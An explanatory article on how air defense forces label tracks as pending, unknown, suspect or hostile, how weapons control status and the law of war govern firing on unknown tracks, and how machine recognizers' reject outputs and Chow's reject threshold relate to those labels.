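# The "unknown" category in air defense identification and the reject outputs of machine recognizers

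## Track categories and recognizer outputs

Air defense identification means establishing what a detected aircraft or missile is and which side it belongs to. Military forces use radar, radio queries, flight plans, eyesight and software that matches sensor data against known aircraft types. They label each object on the display as friend, hostile, neutral, unknown or one of a few other categories. Commanders set permissions to fire according to these labels, so the choice of label can decide whether a crew shoots.

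Many aircraft never get a definite label because they are too far away, fly without a working radio, or give off signals that fit nothing in particular. The "unknown" category exists for these aircraft. Designers of recognition software similarly let it decline to name a type when the data do not support one, an output engineers call a reject. The two look so similar that an engineer could easily map a reject directly to "unknown," and whether that is a mistake depends on what each one means.

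### From echo to track

When a warship's radar picks up an echo in a patch of sky that was empty on the previous sweep, the crew has a contact. *Joint Military Symbology* (2014), the US Department of Defense standard for how American forces draw and name objects on their displays, defines "contact" as the air-intercept term for an unevaluated target. As later sweeps detect the object again, software joins the echoes into a track, a running record of the object's position and motion, and assigns the track a number.

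The ship then shares the track over Link 16, the jam-resistant radio network on which US and NATO forces exchange tactical data. Link 16 messages have fixed formats, each for a specific purpose. Northrop Grumman's guidebook *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking* lists one format for reporting air tracks and another for passing on the results of radio identification queries. Units use a third, the track management message, to change a track's identity or to report that they have identified the same aircraft differently.

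A crew can know precisely where an aircraft is without knowing whose it is. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a manual for American units new to Link 16, describes a track quality score that measures only positional accuracy. The score runs from 0 to 15, with 15 reserved for positions accurate to better than 50 feet.

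### The seven categories

The labels themselves come from a NATO agreement, STANAG 1241, whose definitions the Department of Defense adopted for its own standard. In slightly shortened form they are:

| Category | Meaning | Display color |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Available for reporting, but has not yet gone through identification | Yellow |
| Unknown | Evaluated, but not identified | Yellow |
| Assumed friend | Taken for a friend on the strength of its characteristics, behavior or origin | Cyan |
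| Friend | Belongs to a nation, faction or group that is friendly | Cyan |
| Neutral | Shows by its characteristics, behavior, origin or nationality that it neither helps nor opposes friendly forces | Green |
| Suspect | Potentially hostile, judging by its characteristics, behavior, origin or nationality | Red |
| Hostile | Shows by its characteristics, behavior or origin that it threatens friendly forces | Red |

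The definitions list nationality as a ground for "suspect" but not for "hostile", so on a literal reading an aircraft from an enemy country is suspect until something about it indicates a threat. Permission to fire comes from separate orders, and the definition of "hostile" includes a warning that the label "does not necessarily imply clearance to engage".

These definitions have been stable and have changed much less than the symbols that represent them. The Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2022) has replaced the 2014 edition, and NATO (2023) has issued a new edition of its symbol manual, APP-6. Yet the Department of the Army's *Military Symbols*, a field manual that draws on both, still lists the 2005 edition of STANAG 1241 as the agreement on identities.

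### Pending and unknown

The standard distinguishes between the two yellow rows in the table, pending and unknown, though everyday English would call both "unknown." A pending track has not yet been through identification, while an unknown track has been through it without success, so only "unknown" is a finding. The Department of Defense excludes pending from its six standard identities and calls it "a valid condition" alongside them.

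The difference between "unknown" and "pending" matters most to people who did not evaluate the track themselves. Suppose a missile battery ashore receives the warship's track over Link 16. If the track is labeled "unknown", the battery commander can infer that the ship has already tried at least some of its means of identification, so it may be better to look for a different source of evidence than to repeat them. If the label is "pending", the commander can't infer this, and the easiest next step may be to ask the ship to try its usual means of identification.

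The displays do little to show this distinction. Both categories are yellow and differ only in the outline of the symbol, which is solid for unknown and broken for pending. The Department of the Army's tables of symbol shapes list pending under unknown as a variant, much as they list assumed friend under friend. This makes sense for assumed friend, which is a weaker version of the same conclusion, but less sense for pending, which means that no conclusion has been reached.

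The definition of unknown also has a gap, because it requires an evaluation but does not specify how thorough it must be. A track can be labeled unknown after failing to answer one radio query or after every sensor in the fleet has failed to identify it, and the label does not record the reason. Recognition software that reports only "reject" has the same gap.

### How "unknown assumed enemy" became "suspect"

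On older data links, a crew could report a track that worried them as "unknown assumed enemy". Link 16 renamed that category "suspect" and also added "neutral".

The old phrase combined two statements. "Unknown" meant that identification had failed, and "assumed enemy" was an instruction for how to regard the track in the meantime. A reader could easily take the first as the reason for the second. Under the current definitions, a track is "suspect" only if something about its characteristics, behavior, origin or nationality points toward hostility. Failure to identify it is not enough, so an aircraft about which the crew has learned nothing is "unknown."

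The older wording was in use in July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus full of civilians. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later discussed a crewman's report of a military identification signal from the aircraft. Crowe said that even without that report, the plane would have stayed "unidentified, assumed hostile" and the crew would have treated it as a potential threat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The phrase differs slightly from the data-link label, but it also joins a lack of identity to a presumption of hostility.

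Renaming a category does not guarantee that people will treat it differently. The old and new vocabularies also overlapped for years, because the older links stayed in use after Link 16 entered American service in the mid-to-late 1980s. Some ground stations forward tracks in both directions between Link 16 and Link 11. Suspicious aircraft that behave like airliners remained an awkward case under the new vocabulary. The 2014 standard uses the code word "zombie" for a suspect air track that obeys air traffic control rules or follows a recognized traffic pattern.

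### What a radio query can establish

The warship's crew now tries to move the aircraft's track out of pending. The usual first step is identification friend or foe (IFF). The ship transmits a coded radio query toward the aircraft. If the aircraft carries a suitable transponder, the device detects the query and transmits a coded reply. The ship's equipment checks the reply and matches its direction and range to the radar track. A valid reply supports the label "friend".

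The method took its present form because early versions were too easy to confuse or imitate. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993) describes two early attempts. In 1937 the British strung a wire along the fuselage of test aircraft and used a rotating cam to open and close a switch in it, so that the plane's radar echo grew and shrank in a regular pattern. This worked for a single aircraft but not for groups, whose patterns overlapped. In 1939 the US Navy mounted rotating metal rods on a destroyer to similar effect, but any enemy could have copied them. Transponders followed, at first replying on the radar's own frequency and later on separate ones. Military and civilian aircraft now share the same frequencies, 1.03 gigahertz for queries and 1.09 for replies, which date from a system that the US Naval Research Laboratory began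 in 1942. The military system, known as Mark XII, differs in having an encrypted mode, in which only a transponder with the right key can produce the right answer. Later equipment uses stronger encryption but works on the same principle.

An encrypted reply is good evidence because an enemy would need the key to fake one. A reply in the open civilian modes is much weaker evidence, because anyone can buy the equipment.

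An aircraft that does not answer correctly may be an enemy, but it may also be a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or last week's code, an allied aircraft that never had the equipment, or an airliner, which has no military key. The Defense Science Board (1996), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, noted that IFF sorts targets into only two groups, those that reply as friends and those that do not, and described the second group as "not a friend, but not necessarily a hostile". Even "not a friend" is too strong, because the panel also urged the services to make sure that their existing Mark XII sets "really work", which implies that some friends do not answer.

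How likely a silent aircraft is to be hostile depends on the mix of aircraft in the area. If 200 aircraft are over a battlefield, 190 of them friendly and 10 hostile, and one friendly transponder in ten fails, then 19 friendly and 10 hostile aircraft will not answer the crew's queries. About two in three silent aircraft are therefore friendly. The Office of Technology Assessment likewise noted that where the United States has overwhelming air superiority, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably one of its own. If the proportions were reversed, silence would be a serious warning, but in neither case does it prove that an aircraft is hostile.

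Link 16 can also confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is hostile. Every unit on the network regularly broadcasts its own encrypted position and identity, which the Air Land Sea Application Center counts among the network's most important benefits for preventing attacks on friends. An aircraft that does not broadcast may only be off the network.

### What a recognizer reports

To get positive evidence of the identity of an aircraft that does not cooperate, the crew has to rely on features the aircraft cannot hide, such as the radar echo from its engines. Radar waves enter a jet's air intakes and bounce off the spinning fan or compressor blades, whose motion very slightly shifts the frequency of the returning waves. The pattern of shifts, known as jet engine modulation, is characteristic of the engine model.

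Radar can also help identify an aircraft by its shape. A typical radar pulse lasts about a microsecond, during which radio waves travel 300 meters, so a fighter shows up as a blob. A pulse of a few nanoseconds is only a meter or so long and can separate the reflections from different parts of the airframe, producing a profile that software can compare with a catalog. The Office of Technology Assessment recognized early on that the catalog would have to cover every potentially hostile aircraft from every angle, because an aircraft's profile from the side looks nothing like its profile from the front.

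A recognizer is software that turns such data into the name of a type, and its library is the set of types it can name. Most current recognizers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples instead of consulting stored profiles, but the list of names is still fixed when training ends. For each new piece of data, the recognizer computes a score for every type in the library, and in the simplest design it reports the type with the highest score. This is a forced choice, so an aircraft whose type is not in the library is still given the name of a type that is.

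One might hope that the recognizer would at least look unsure. It often does not, and a small calculation shows why. Take a library of three fighters, the F-14, the F-16 and the Su-27, and a recognizer that first gives each a raw score *s* for how well it fits. A common formula, the softmax, converts the raw scores into shares that add up to 100 percent:

share of type *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + exp(*s*₃))

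Suppose an F-14 produces raw scores of 9, 4 and 3. The F-14's share is about 99 percent. A cruise missile, which resembles none of the three, might produce raw scores of −6, −11 and −12. All three shares would be the same as before, because the formula depends only on the gaps between scores. The low raw scores indicate that nothing fits, but the conversion discards that information. The problem is worse in real networks, which do not reliably give unfamiliar objects low raw scores.

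A recognizer that must choose from a catalog of stored profiles does no better, because it always picks the nearest one, however distant. Adding an "other" entry helps only to the extent that its training examples resemble later inputs.

### Three reasons to decline

Alternatively, designers can let the recognizer reject an input. They set the rejection threshold according to how serious each kind of error is. Rejections can occur in quite different situations, and jet engine modulation provides an example of each.

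An **ambiguity reject** occurs when two or more types in the library fit the data about equally well. For example, the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same Pratt & Whitney engine, so a recognizer that goes by engines alone may be unable to distinguish them even with an excellent signal. The signal still shows that the aircraft is very unlikely to be a fighter, because fighters have smaller, faster fans than transports. Reporting "unknown" instead of "757 or C-17" discards this information.

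A **novelty reject** occurs when the signal is good but nothing in the library fits it. Some American F-16s have General Electric engines and others have Pratt & Whitney engines. If the library contains only the Pratt & Whitney version, and no other entry has the General Electric engine, an F-16 with that engine will match nothing, even though the air force that flies it knows it well. An enemy can also cause novelty deliberately. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that an enemy who learned which features the software relied on could try to suppress or alter them.

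A **poor-input reject** occurs when the data are too weak or damaged to judge. For example, jet engine modulation can be measured only when the radar views the intake or exhaust from a suitable angle. An aircraft flying across the radar's line of sight may hide its fan blades entirely, leaving the recognizer nothing to compare with the library. Such a reject results from the viewing angle and gives almost no information about the aircraft. If the aircraft turns, the recognizer may identify it on the next look.

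### Type and allegiance

All of these outputs, including the successful ones, concern the aircraft's type, while the track categories concern its allegiance. Link 16 messages record the two in separate fields. In the Air Land Sea Application Center's example, a single track has "friend" in the identity field, "fighter" in the platform field, "FA-18" in the specific type field and "Canada" in the nationality field. A recognizer can help with the platform and specific type, but it has no direct access to the identity or nationality.

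For much of the Cold War, the distinction between an aircraft's type and its allegiance hardly mattered in Europe. NATO and the Warsaw Pact flew different aircraft, so anyone who could identify the type could usually identify the side. Type is still evidence of allegiance wherever only one side flies it, but that is less often the case now that both Western and Soviet equipment has spread around the world. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that allies and enemies used the same equipment in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Defense Science Board gave Mirages and F-16s as examples of aircraft that might appear on both sides of a regional war. In such a war, a recognizer can correctly identify a Mirage and still leave the crew with an unknown track.

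A track's allegiance can also be clear when the recognizer cannot name the aircraft's type. If an airborne radar follows an aircraft from the moment it takes off from an enemy airfield, few people would doubt whose it is. This inference lasts only as long as the track does. If the aircraft passes behind a mountain and a new echo appears on the other side, the radar cannot show that the echo came from that airfield. Similarly, the recognizer issues a novelty reject for the F-16 whose engine is missing from the library, but if the aircraft answers an encrypted query correctly, the proper label for the track is "friend".

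The Defense Science Board described combat identification as a process that combines several sources and ends in one of four declarations: friendly, hostile, neutral or "don't know". "Don't know" means that the target's allegiance is still undetermined after weighing all the available evidence. A recognizer is one of the sources that feed this process, and its reject output means only that it did not recognize the target's type, so either result can occur without the other.

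## What doctrine and law permit against an unknown track

The warship's crew has queried the aircraft, checked the flight plans and run the recognizer, but the track is still unknown. Whether they may fire on it depends largely on standing orders for the whole area. Those orders can change from one day to the next, so permission to fire can change even if the aircraft and its label stay the same.

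The main public source for the American rules is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (JP 3-01, 2017), which commanders must follow unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* compares the Air Force's own manual with a newer edition of JP 3-01, dated 6 April 2023, and notes that one word changed in the definition of combat identification, from "attaining" to "achieving". Other parts may have changed more, so the 2017 edition, whose full text is public, is a good but perhaps inexact guide to American practice.

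### Positive and procedural identification

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide identification methods into positive and procedural. Positive identification rests on physical evidence, such as an IFF reply, the position reports that friendly units broadcast, an authenticated radio report that matches a radar contact, or a clear view of the aircraft. It also includes non-cooperative target recognition, which means identifying an aircraft without its cooperation. A recognizer does this, so a type it names counts as positive evidence, but the list does not include a reject.

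Procedural identification relies on the airspace plan, which separates friendly traffic by place, altitude, heading, time or maneuver. Planners might, for example, tell returning strike aircraft to cross the coast at one point, between 10,000 and 12,000 feet, within a ten-minute window. The crew assumes that an aircraft following these rules is friendly, and may assume that one breaking them is hostile if nobody has positively identified it.

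That last rule can give a reject too much influence. A damaged friendly fighter with a dead transponder might cut across a restricted zone to reach its base. If only friendly forces fly that type, a recognizer that identified it could save the pilot. But if the fighter is crossing the radar's line of sight, the recognizer may issue a poor-input reject instead. The crew may then treat the fighter as hostile because it has broken the rules and nobody has positively identified it, even though the reject is not evidence against it.

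The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) describes electronic identification methods as the fastest and most reliable, and says crews may still need visual and procedural methods, though these are less practical. A recognizer is therefore one of the preferred methods, and when it fails, crews are more likely to need the less practical ones.

Crews can also extend an identification from one aircraft to its neighbors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this formation assessment and describe it as "guilt by association". If the recognizer identifies one of four aircraft as an enemy fighter and rejects the other three, the crew may label all four hostile because they are flying together. This is reasonable if they really are a formation, but if one is a friendly pilot chasing the other three, the crew could shoot him down. Crews can also make the opposite error and mistake an enemy for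 a friendly aircraft because it is flying close to one.

### The identification matrix

To apply these methods consistently, crews use an identification matrix, a logic tree that sorts each track into a category. They keep applying it for as long as the track exists. The joint force commander, who is in charge of all the services' forces in an operation, approves the criteria and the meanings of the labels. NATO's definitions are therefore a starting point, and "hostile" may mean something slightly different from one operation to the next.

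JP 3-01 describes the matrix without giving a worked one, and refers readers to a more detailed manual for the identification process. The current version is ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), some of whose appendices are on a classified network. An invented and much simplified matrix can still show how the logic works:

1. Has the aircraft given a valid encrypted reply? If so, label it friend.
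2. Does it match a civilian flight plan and transponder code? If so, label it neutral.
3. Has the recognizer named a type that only the enemy flies? If so, label it suspect, or hostile if it is also on an attack course.
4. Is it following the rules for friendly traffic? If so, label it assumed friend.
5. If none of these applies, label it unknown.

An enemy bomber might slip into the lane for returning strike aircraft. If the recognizer recognizes the bomber, the track becomes suspect at step 3, but if it gives a reject output, the track passes to step 4 and becomes an assumed friend. To counter this tactic, the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest using fighter patrols to inspect returning strike groups for enemy aircraft following them home.

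A yes-or-no question can also treat evidence and the lack of it alike. At step 3 of the example, "the recognizer named a friendly type" and "the recognizer named nothing" both count as "no". A third branch for rejects would fix this, but adding new track categories to go with it would be harder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise planners to consider limiting the number of categories, because units' data links and displays handle identification messages differently and the resulting confusion can cause fratricide.

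### Authority to identify, commit and engage

Putting a label on a track, preparing to attack it and attacking it are separate decisions, and each requires its own authority.

Identification authority is the power to assign the label. Commit authority is the power to order a unit to prepare, for example by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a missile battery to track the target. Engagement authority is the power to order the attack. One officer may hold both commit and engagement authority, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff still treat the two decisions as separate. A senior commander may delegate commit authority and keep engagement authority so that a junior officer does not escalate a conflict by accident.

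The separation between committing to a target and firing on it is especially useful for unknown tracks, because committing can be a way of finding out what the target is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow commanders to send fighters toward tracks that are hostile, potentially hostile or unknown. A pilot who flies alongside may see an airliner's windows within minutes, before anyone has fired. An unknown label can therefore justify interception even when there are no grounds for an attack.

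The authority to engage is held at different levels of command for different kinds of target. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's example, a sector commander or someone more senior keeps it for enemy aircraft, missile batteries hold it for ballistic missiles, and the lowest-level short-range units hold it for drones and cruise missiles. This is partly because ballistic missiles arrive within minutes. Poor identification can move the authority back to a higher level. The U.S. Air Force notes that when means of combat identification are limited, the lowest level with authority to engage may be the control and reporting center, a ground radar facility that manages a whole sector.

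A battery under centralized control must ask permission to engage each track. Under decentralized control, its superiors watch and intervene when necessary. If it loses all communications, its commander takes full responsibility and works from the last orders received. An unknown track is hardest to deal with then, because the battery can no longer ask other units what they have seen.

### Automatic identification

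Some weapon systems can assign the label themselves. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give as examples aircraft carriers, ships with Aegis (the US Navy's system for linking radars to missiles), and Patriot, a land-based missile system. Automatic identification reduces the crew's workload and is faster when the sky is crowded, but the Joint Chiefs describe it as having "no man in the loop" and warn that it can lead to mistaken identification, fratricide, attacks on civilians, or "inadvertent protection for the enemy".

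Software may cause fratricide if it wrongly labels a friend as hostile, and it has caused a leaker if it wrongly labels an attacker as a friend. Making it more reluctant to label a track "hostile" reduces the risk of fratricide but can increase the risk of leakers.

In theory, requiring separate authority to engage should keep a wrong automatic label from leading a unit to fire. How well this works depends on the standing orders. If they allow units to fire on anything labeled hostile, the label largely determines whether they fire, and an operator with ten seconds to decide may have little basis for challenging it. Investigators examined this problem after Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

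### Weapons free, tight and hold

The standing order is the weapons control status. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define three:

- Under weapons free, units may fire on any target "not positively identified as friendly".
- Under weapons tight, the normal status, they may fire only on targets identified as hostile.
- Under weapons hold, they may fire only in self-defense or when a proper higher authority orders it.

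All three are subject to the rules of engagement. The table applies the definitions literally to the seven track categories. A "yes" means only that the weapons control status does not forbid firing. The table leaves out self-defense and specific orders to fire.

| Track category | Weapons free | Weapons tight | Weapons hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | Yes | No | No |
| Unknown | Yes | No | No |
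| Suspect | Yes | No | No |
| Hostile | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assumed friend | Unclear | No | No |
| Neutral | Yes on the bare wording, but other rules protect neutrals | No | No |
| Friend | No | No | No |

Pending, unknown and suspect have identical rows. The distinctions among them matter for deciding what to investigate and where to send fighters, but they don't change what the weapons control status permits. Under weapons free, a track that nobody has examined is as open to engagement as one that every sensor in the fleet has failed to identify.

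Weapons free spares only targets positively identified as friendly, so the status of an "assumed friend" is unclear. An aircraft may get that label just by staying in the right lane, which is procedural identification. The definition also doesn't spare neutral aircraft, such as a correctly identified airliner. No sensible commander would read it as permission to shoot one down, and the rules of engagement and the law of war would forbid it, but those protections come from outside the definition.

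For recognizers, the most important comparison is between the first two columns. A reject that leaves a track unknown protects the people on board under weapons tight but exposes them under weapons free, when only a positive identification as friendly would exclude them from the permitted targets. An engineer who makes a recognizer reject more often as a precaution is therefore right under weapons tight but may be badly wrong under weapons free.

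The recognizer may not have the current weapons control status. Tracks and their labels travel over data links, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that American forces generally announce the status by voice and text chat. At any one time, the status can also differ between weapons, between areas, and between aircraft and ballistic missiles. A battery commander has to match the label to the status that applies, possibly while a new one is being announced over the radio.

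### When leakers are the greater danger

A commander might permit firing on unidentified aircraft because waiting can also kill people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of many enemy aircraft and cruise missiles attacking at once, possibly with weapons of mass destruction. A commander may then have to accept weaker identification, and a higher risk of fratricide, to reduce the chance that an attacking aircraft or missile gets through.

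Suppose 20 unidentified tracks are converging on a port. The commander believes that 16 are cruise missiles and 4 are friendly aircraft with failed transponders, but does not know which are which. A fighter needs a minute to inspect each track, and the first missiles will arrive in four minutes, so it can inspect only four tracks before then, and most of the missiles will still be unidentified. Firing on everything might kill four friendly crews. If the missiles have small conventional warheads and the port is nearly empty, holding fire on the doubtful tracks could be the better choice. If one of them might carry a nuclear warhead, holding fire is much harder to defend.

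The commander can do better by asking whether the object is a missile, rather than which model it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that rules of engagement should normally allow crews to attack cruise and ballistic missiles as soon as they detect them, partly because these missiles have distinctive flight profiles. The exact model hardly matters for that decision. A recognizer that cannot distinguish between two models of cruise missile could still give the crew what they need if it reports both candidates instead of just "reject".

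Fear of leakers also affects how commanders divide the airspace. They usually give fighters and missile batteries separate zones to reduce the chance that a battery will hit a friendly fighter. When the enemy is using low-flying cruise missiles, they may combine the zones to use every available weapon, accepting more risk to their own pilots. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider this appropriate only when commanders have high confidence in the shared picture of the airspace and can keep missiles from targeting friendly fighters.

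None of this gives a crew general permission to guess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also tell units to take every opportunity that time allows to resolve doubts about a track before firing. They leave the final balance to the commander and set no numerical confidence level. More worryingly, when they discuss that balance, they weigh the risk of attackers getting through against the risk of fratricide and don't mention airliners, although they explicitly mention civilians when warning about automatic identification. A commander who considered only those two risks would overlook civilians, who have the strongest claim to protection.

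### Self-defense

Regardless of the permissions in the table, unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, which a crew has to infer from the other side's actions.

The track category is not part of this test, so a ship under weapons hold may shoot at an attacking unknown aircraft without first relabeling the track. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that a unit directly threatened by a missile may normally engage it whether it is "friend or foe". This is reasonable because a stray friendly missile can also sink a ship.

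Forces acting in self-defense should try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit, and should use no more force than a decisive response requires. The right of self-defense covers other American forces nearby, but it covers anyone else only if the mission's rules of engagement name them. U.S. Air Force doctrine on protecting forces refers readers to the special instructions for each operation.

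Identity still matters in practice because it affects how people interpret behavior. A descending aircraft that the crew knows to be an airliner is probably going to land. If the track is unknown, the same descent can look like the start of an attack. The crew may be following the self-defense rule in good faith and still be wrong about the intent.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a similar problem for aircrews who attack enemy air defense radars. In practice, commanders do not always tell these crews about every friendly transmitter in the area, so a crew's equipment may report a friendly radar as "unknown" or "hostile". Unless something positively identifies the radar, the crew may attack it, perhaps in self-defense. The friendly radar is in the same position as the F-16 whose engine is missing from the recognizer's library.

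### Small drones

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 2017 that traditional early warning radars have difficulty detecting and tracking small drones that fly low and slowly. Positive identification can also be difficult, because hostile drones are small and look like friendly ones. Even after a crew identifies a drone, traditional air defense weapons may be poorly suited to hitting it.

When a fighter doesn't answer an IFF radio query, its silence is weak evidence that it may not be friendly. Most small drones have no IFF transponder, so their silence is hardly evidence at all. Suppose 100 friendly drones and 50 hostile ones are over a battlefield, and only one of the friendly drones can answer. After the crew queries all 150, 99 friendly and 50 hostile drones have stayed silent, so the proportions have barely changed.

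Procedural identification may not help much either. A platoon that launches a drone to look over the next hill may have no time to reserve a flight path, and even if it reserves one, a strong wind may push the drone outside it. If crews treated every departure from the plan as a sign of hostility, they would shoot down many of their own drones.

A crew can't fire freely at small drones, even though shooting down a friendly one kills nobody on board. The crew has to be sure that the object is a small drone and not, say, a distant light aircraft, and the missile or its debris could hurt people on the ground. Under weapons tight, the crew also can't fire at a drone that remains unknown until it shows hostile intent, which is hard to judge by appearance because a drone carrying a camera can look just like one carrying a grenade.

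In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's example of delegation, the lowest-level short-range units have authority to engage drones. These units may have the fewest sensors of their own, yet they would be deciding about some of the hardest objects to identify. ALSSA's 2023 manual includes guidance for planning missions against drones, which suggests that the services saw a need for more than the brief treatment in the 2017 doctrine.

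### Legal rules on doubt

Rules of engagement must comply with the law of war, which has its own rules for uncertainty. The best-known ones are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50, if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, attackers must consider that person a civilian. Article 52 applies a similar rule to objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If there is doubt whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, attackers must presume that it is not.

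Article 52 doesn't fit unknown tracks well. It concerns whether an object normally used for civilian purposes has been turned to military use. That covers an airliner that may be carrying troops, but it is harder to apply to a radar echo that could be either an airliner or a bomber, because the crew doesn't know the object's normal use. Article 50 may help, since there may be civilians on board in either case. For most unknown tracks, though, Article 57 probably matters more. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. What is feasible depends on the situation. For example, a crew can send a fighter to look if it has twenty minutes, but not if it has twenty seconds.

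States also disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that Article 50's presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after commanders have assessed the available information. It added that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. On this reading, a slight possibility that a track is civilian would not prevent an attack.

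The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it does not bind American forces. For years, the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* also denied that customary law, which binds states regardless of treaties, contains a presumption of civilian status. The department changed its position in July 2023. The revised manual tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

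The label "unknown" does not by itself indicate that a target is military. To judge that it is, the crew needs other information, such as where the aircraft came from, how it is flying or what else is likely to be in the area, but they do not need certainty. If an unidentified object is flying at 600 miles an hour, fifty feet above the sea and straight toward a warship, the crew has considerable evidence that it is military, even if the recognizer rejects it.

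The presumption also constrains weapons free, a status that lifts one restriction on firing at unknown tracks but cannot make an airliner a lawful target. Weapons free is easiest to justify where commanders have good reason to think that no civilian aircraft are present. The Joint Chiefs of Staff point out that civilian aircraft, even those that an adversary operates, may use international air corridors until the proper authority closes them and notifies pilots. A crew tracking an unknown in an open corridor should therefore take into account that airliners are expected there.

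Why the recognizer rejected a track can also matter here. An ambiguity reject between a Boeing 757 and a C-17 gives the crew a specific reason to think civilians may be on board, but only if the recognizer reports both candidates.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Some defensive systems can attack a track themselves as well as label it. The main American policy on such systems is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) explains that the directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The previous version said "human operator", but the new one defines an operator as a person, so dropping "human" makes little difference.

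The directive requires the department to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing to show that the weapons complete engagements within the time, geographic area and other operational limits that commanders and operators intend. If a system cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

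A reject does not clearly trigger this requirement, because the directive does not specifically address a recognizer that does not identify a target. Suppose a commander has authorized a system to attack only cruise missiles, and its recognizer issues a novelty reject. The system cannot determine whether the target is within the commander's limits, so the natural reading is that it should stop or ask. But if the commander has authorized attacks on anything entering a closed zone, the system may not need to identify the target. The directive's requirements after a reject therefore depend on the commander's intent, which the designers have to build into the system beforehand.

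The directive normally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The 2023 version exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people. Many air and missile defenses fit this description and so don't need the senior review, but the requirement to stop or ask still applies to them.

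The 2023 version may no longer be in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the secretary of defense to issue an update within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline. The memorandum says the update should ensure that AI systems respect "the chain of command and operational authorities", which would presumably include the separate authority to engage. It also orders annual reviews.

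A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the department how it would balance rapid adoption against the danger of enemy manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm" (Gallego, 2026). An enemy could alter signals so that a recognizer labels a friendly aircraft hostile. It could also try to provoke many rejects, which could shield an attack under weapons tight or draw fire onto friendly aircraft under weapons free.

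Under the 2023 rule, a system facing such a flood could get help from an operator only if it could reach one. A Patriot crew sits close to its launchers and can usually respond. An uncrewed interceptor that has lost its radio link has to break off if it can no longer determine whether its target is within the commander's limits, even if the target is a real missile.

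## When a recognizer should decline to name a target

Standing orders and the law govern what a crew may do about a track that stays unknown. How often the recognizer leaves a track unknown depends partly on the threshold its designers set for naming a target. A stricter threshold produces fewer wrong names but leaves more tracks unknown.

### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the standard way to set this threshold in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let *E* be the cost of naming the wrong type and *R* the cost of rejecting, and let a correct name cost nothing. If the recognizer gives its best candidate a probability of *P*, that name will be wrong with probability 1 − *P*, so the expected cost of using it is *E*(1 − *P*). Any other name would be wrong at least as often. Rejecting costs *R* whatever the target is. The recognizer should therefore reject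 when *E*(1 − *P*) is greater than *R*, or equivalently when

1 − *P* > *R*/*E*

Suppose the penalty is 100 for a wrong name and 20 for a reject. The ratio of the reject penalty to the wrong-name penalty is 0.2, so the recognizer should name a type only if that name is at least 80 percent likely to be right. If it gives the F-16 a probability of 70 percent and the Su-27 30 percent, naming the F-16 has an expected penalty of 30, compared with 20 for rejecting, so it should reject.

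The recognizer can follow this rule without exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a ratio of 0.2, it only matters whether the best candidate's probability is above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

If the penalty for rejecting is high enough, a recognizer should never do it. With two types in the library, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 50 percent, so rejecting is never worthwhile if its penalty is more than half the penalty for an error.

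Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from how the reject rate changes with the threshold. Suppose lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.18 makes the recognizer reject 50 more targets out of every 1,000. Each of those 50 had an 18 to 20 percent chance of getting the wrong name, so the change prevents nine or ten errors and gives up about 40 correct names. As the threshold falls further, the crew loses more correct names for each error prevented, reaching about 19 near a threshold of 0.05.

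### Why the rule misses unfamiliar targets

Chow's rule handles ambiguity well. If an engine signal fits the Boeing 757 and the C-17 equally, each gets a probability of about 50 percent, and the recognizer rejects unless the penalty for rejecting is very high. The rule also rejects poor inputs if the recognizer spreads its probabilities more evenly when the data are weak.

A threshold on *P* can completely miss a target of a new type, because *P* is only the probability that the name is right if the target's type is in the library. In the earlier softmax example, the cruise missile and the real F-14 both got a 99 percent share for "F-14". Changing the costs would not help, since any threshold strict enough to reject the missile would also reject the F-14.

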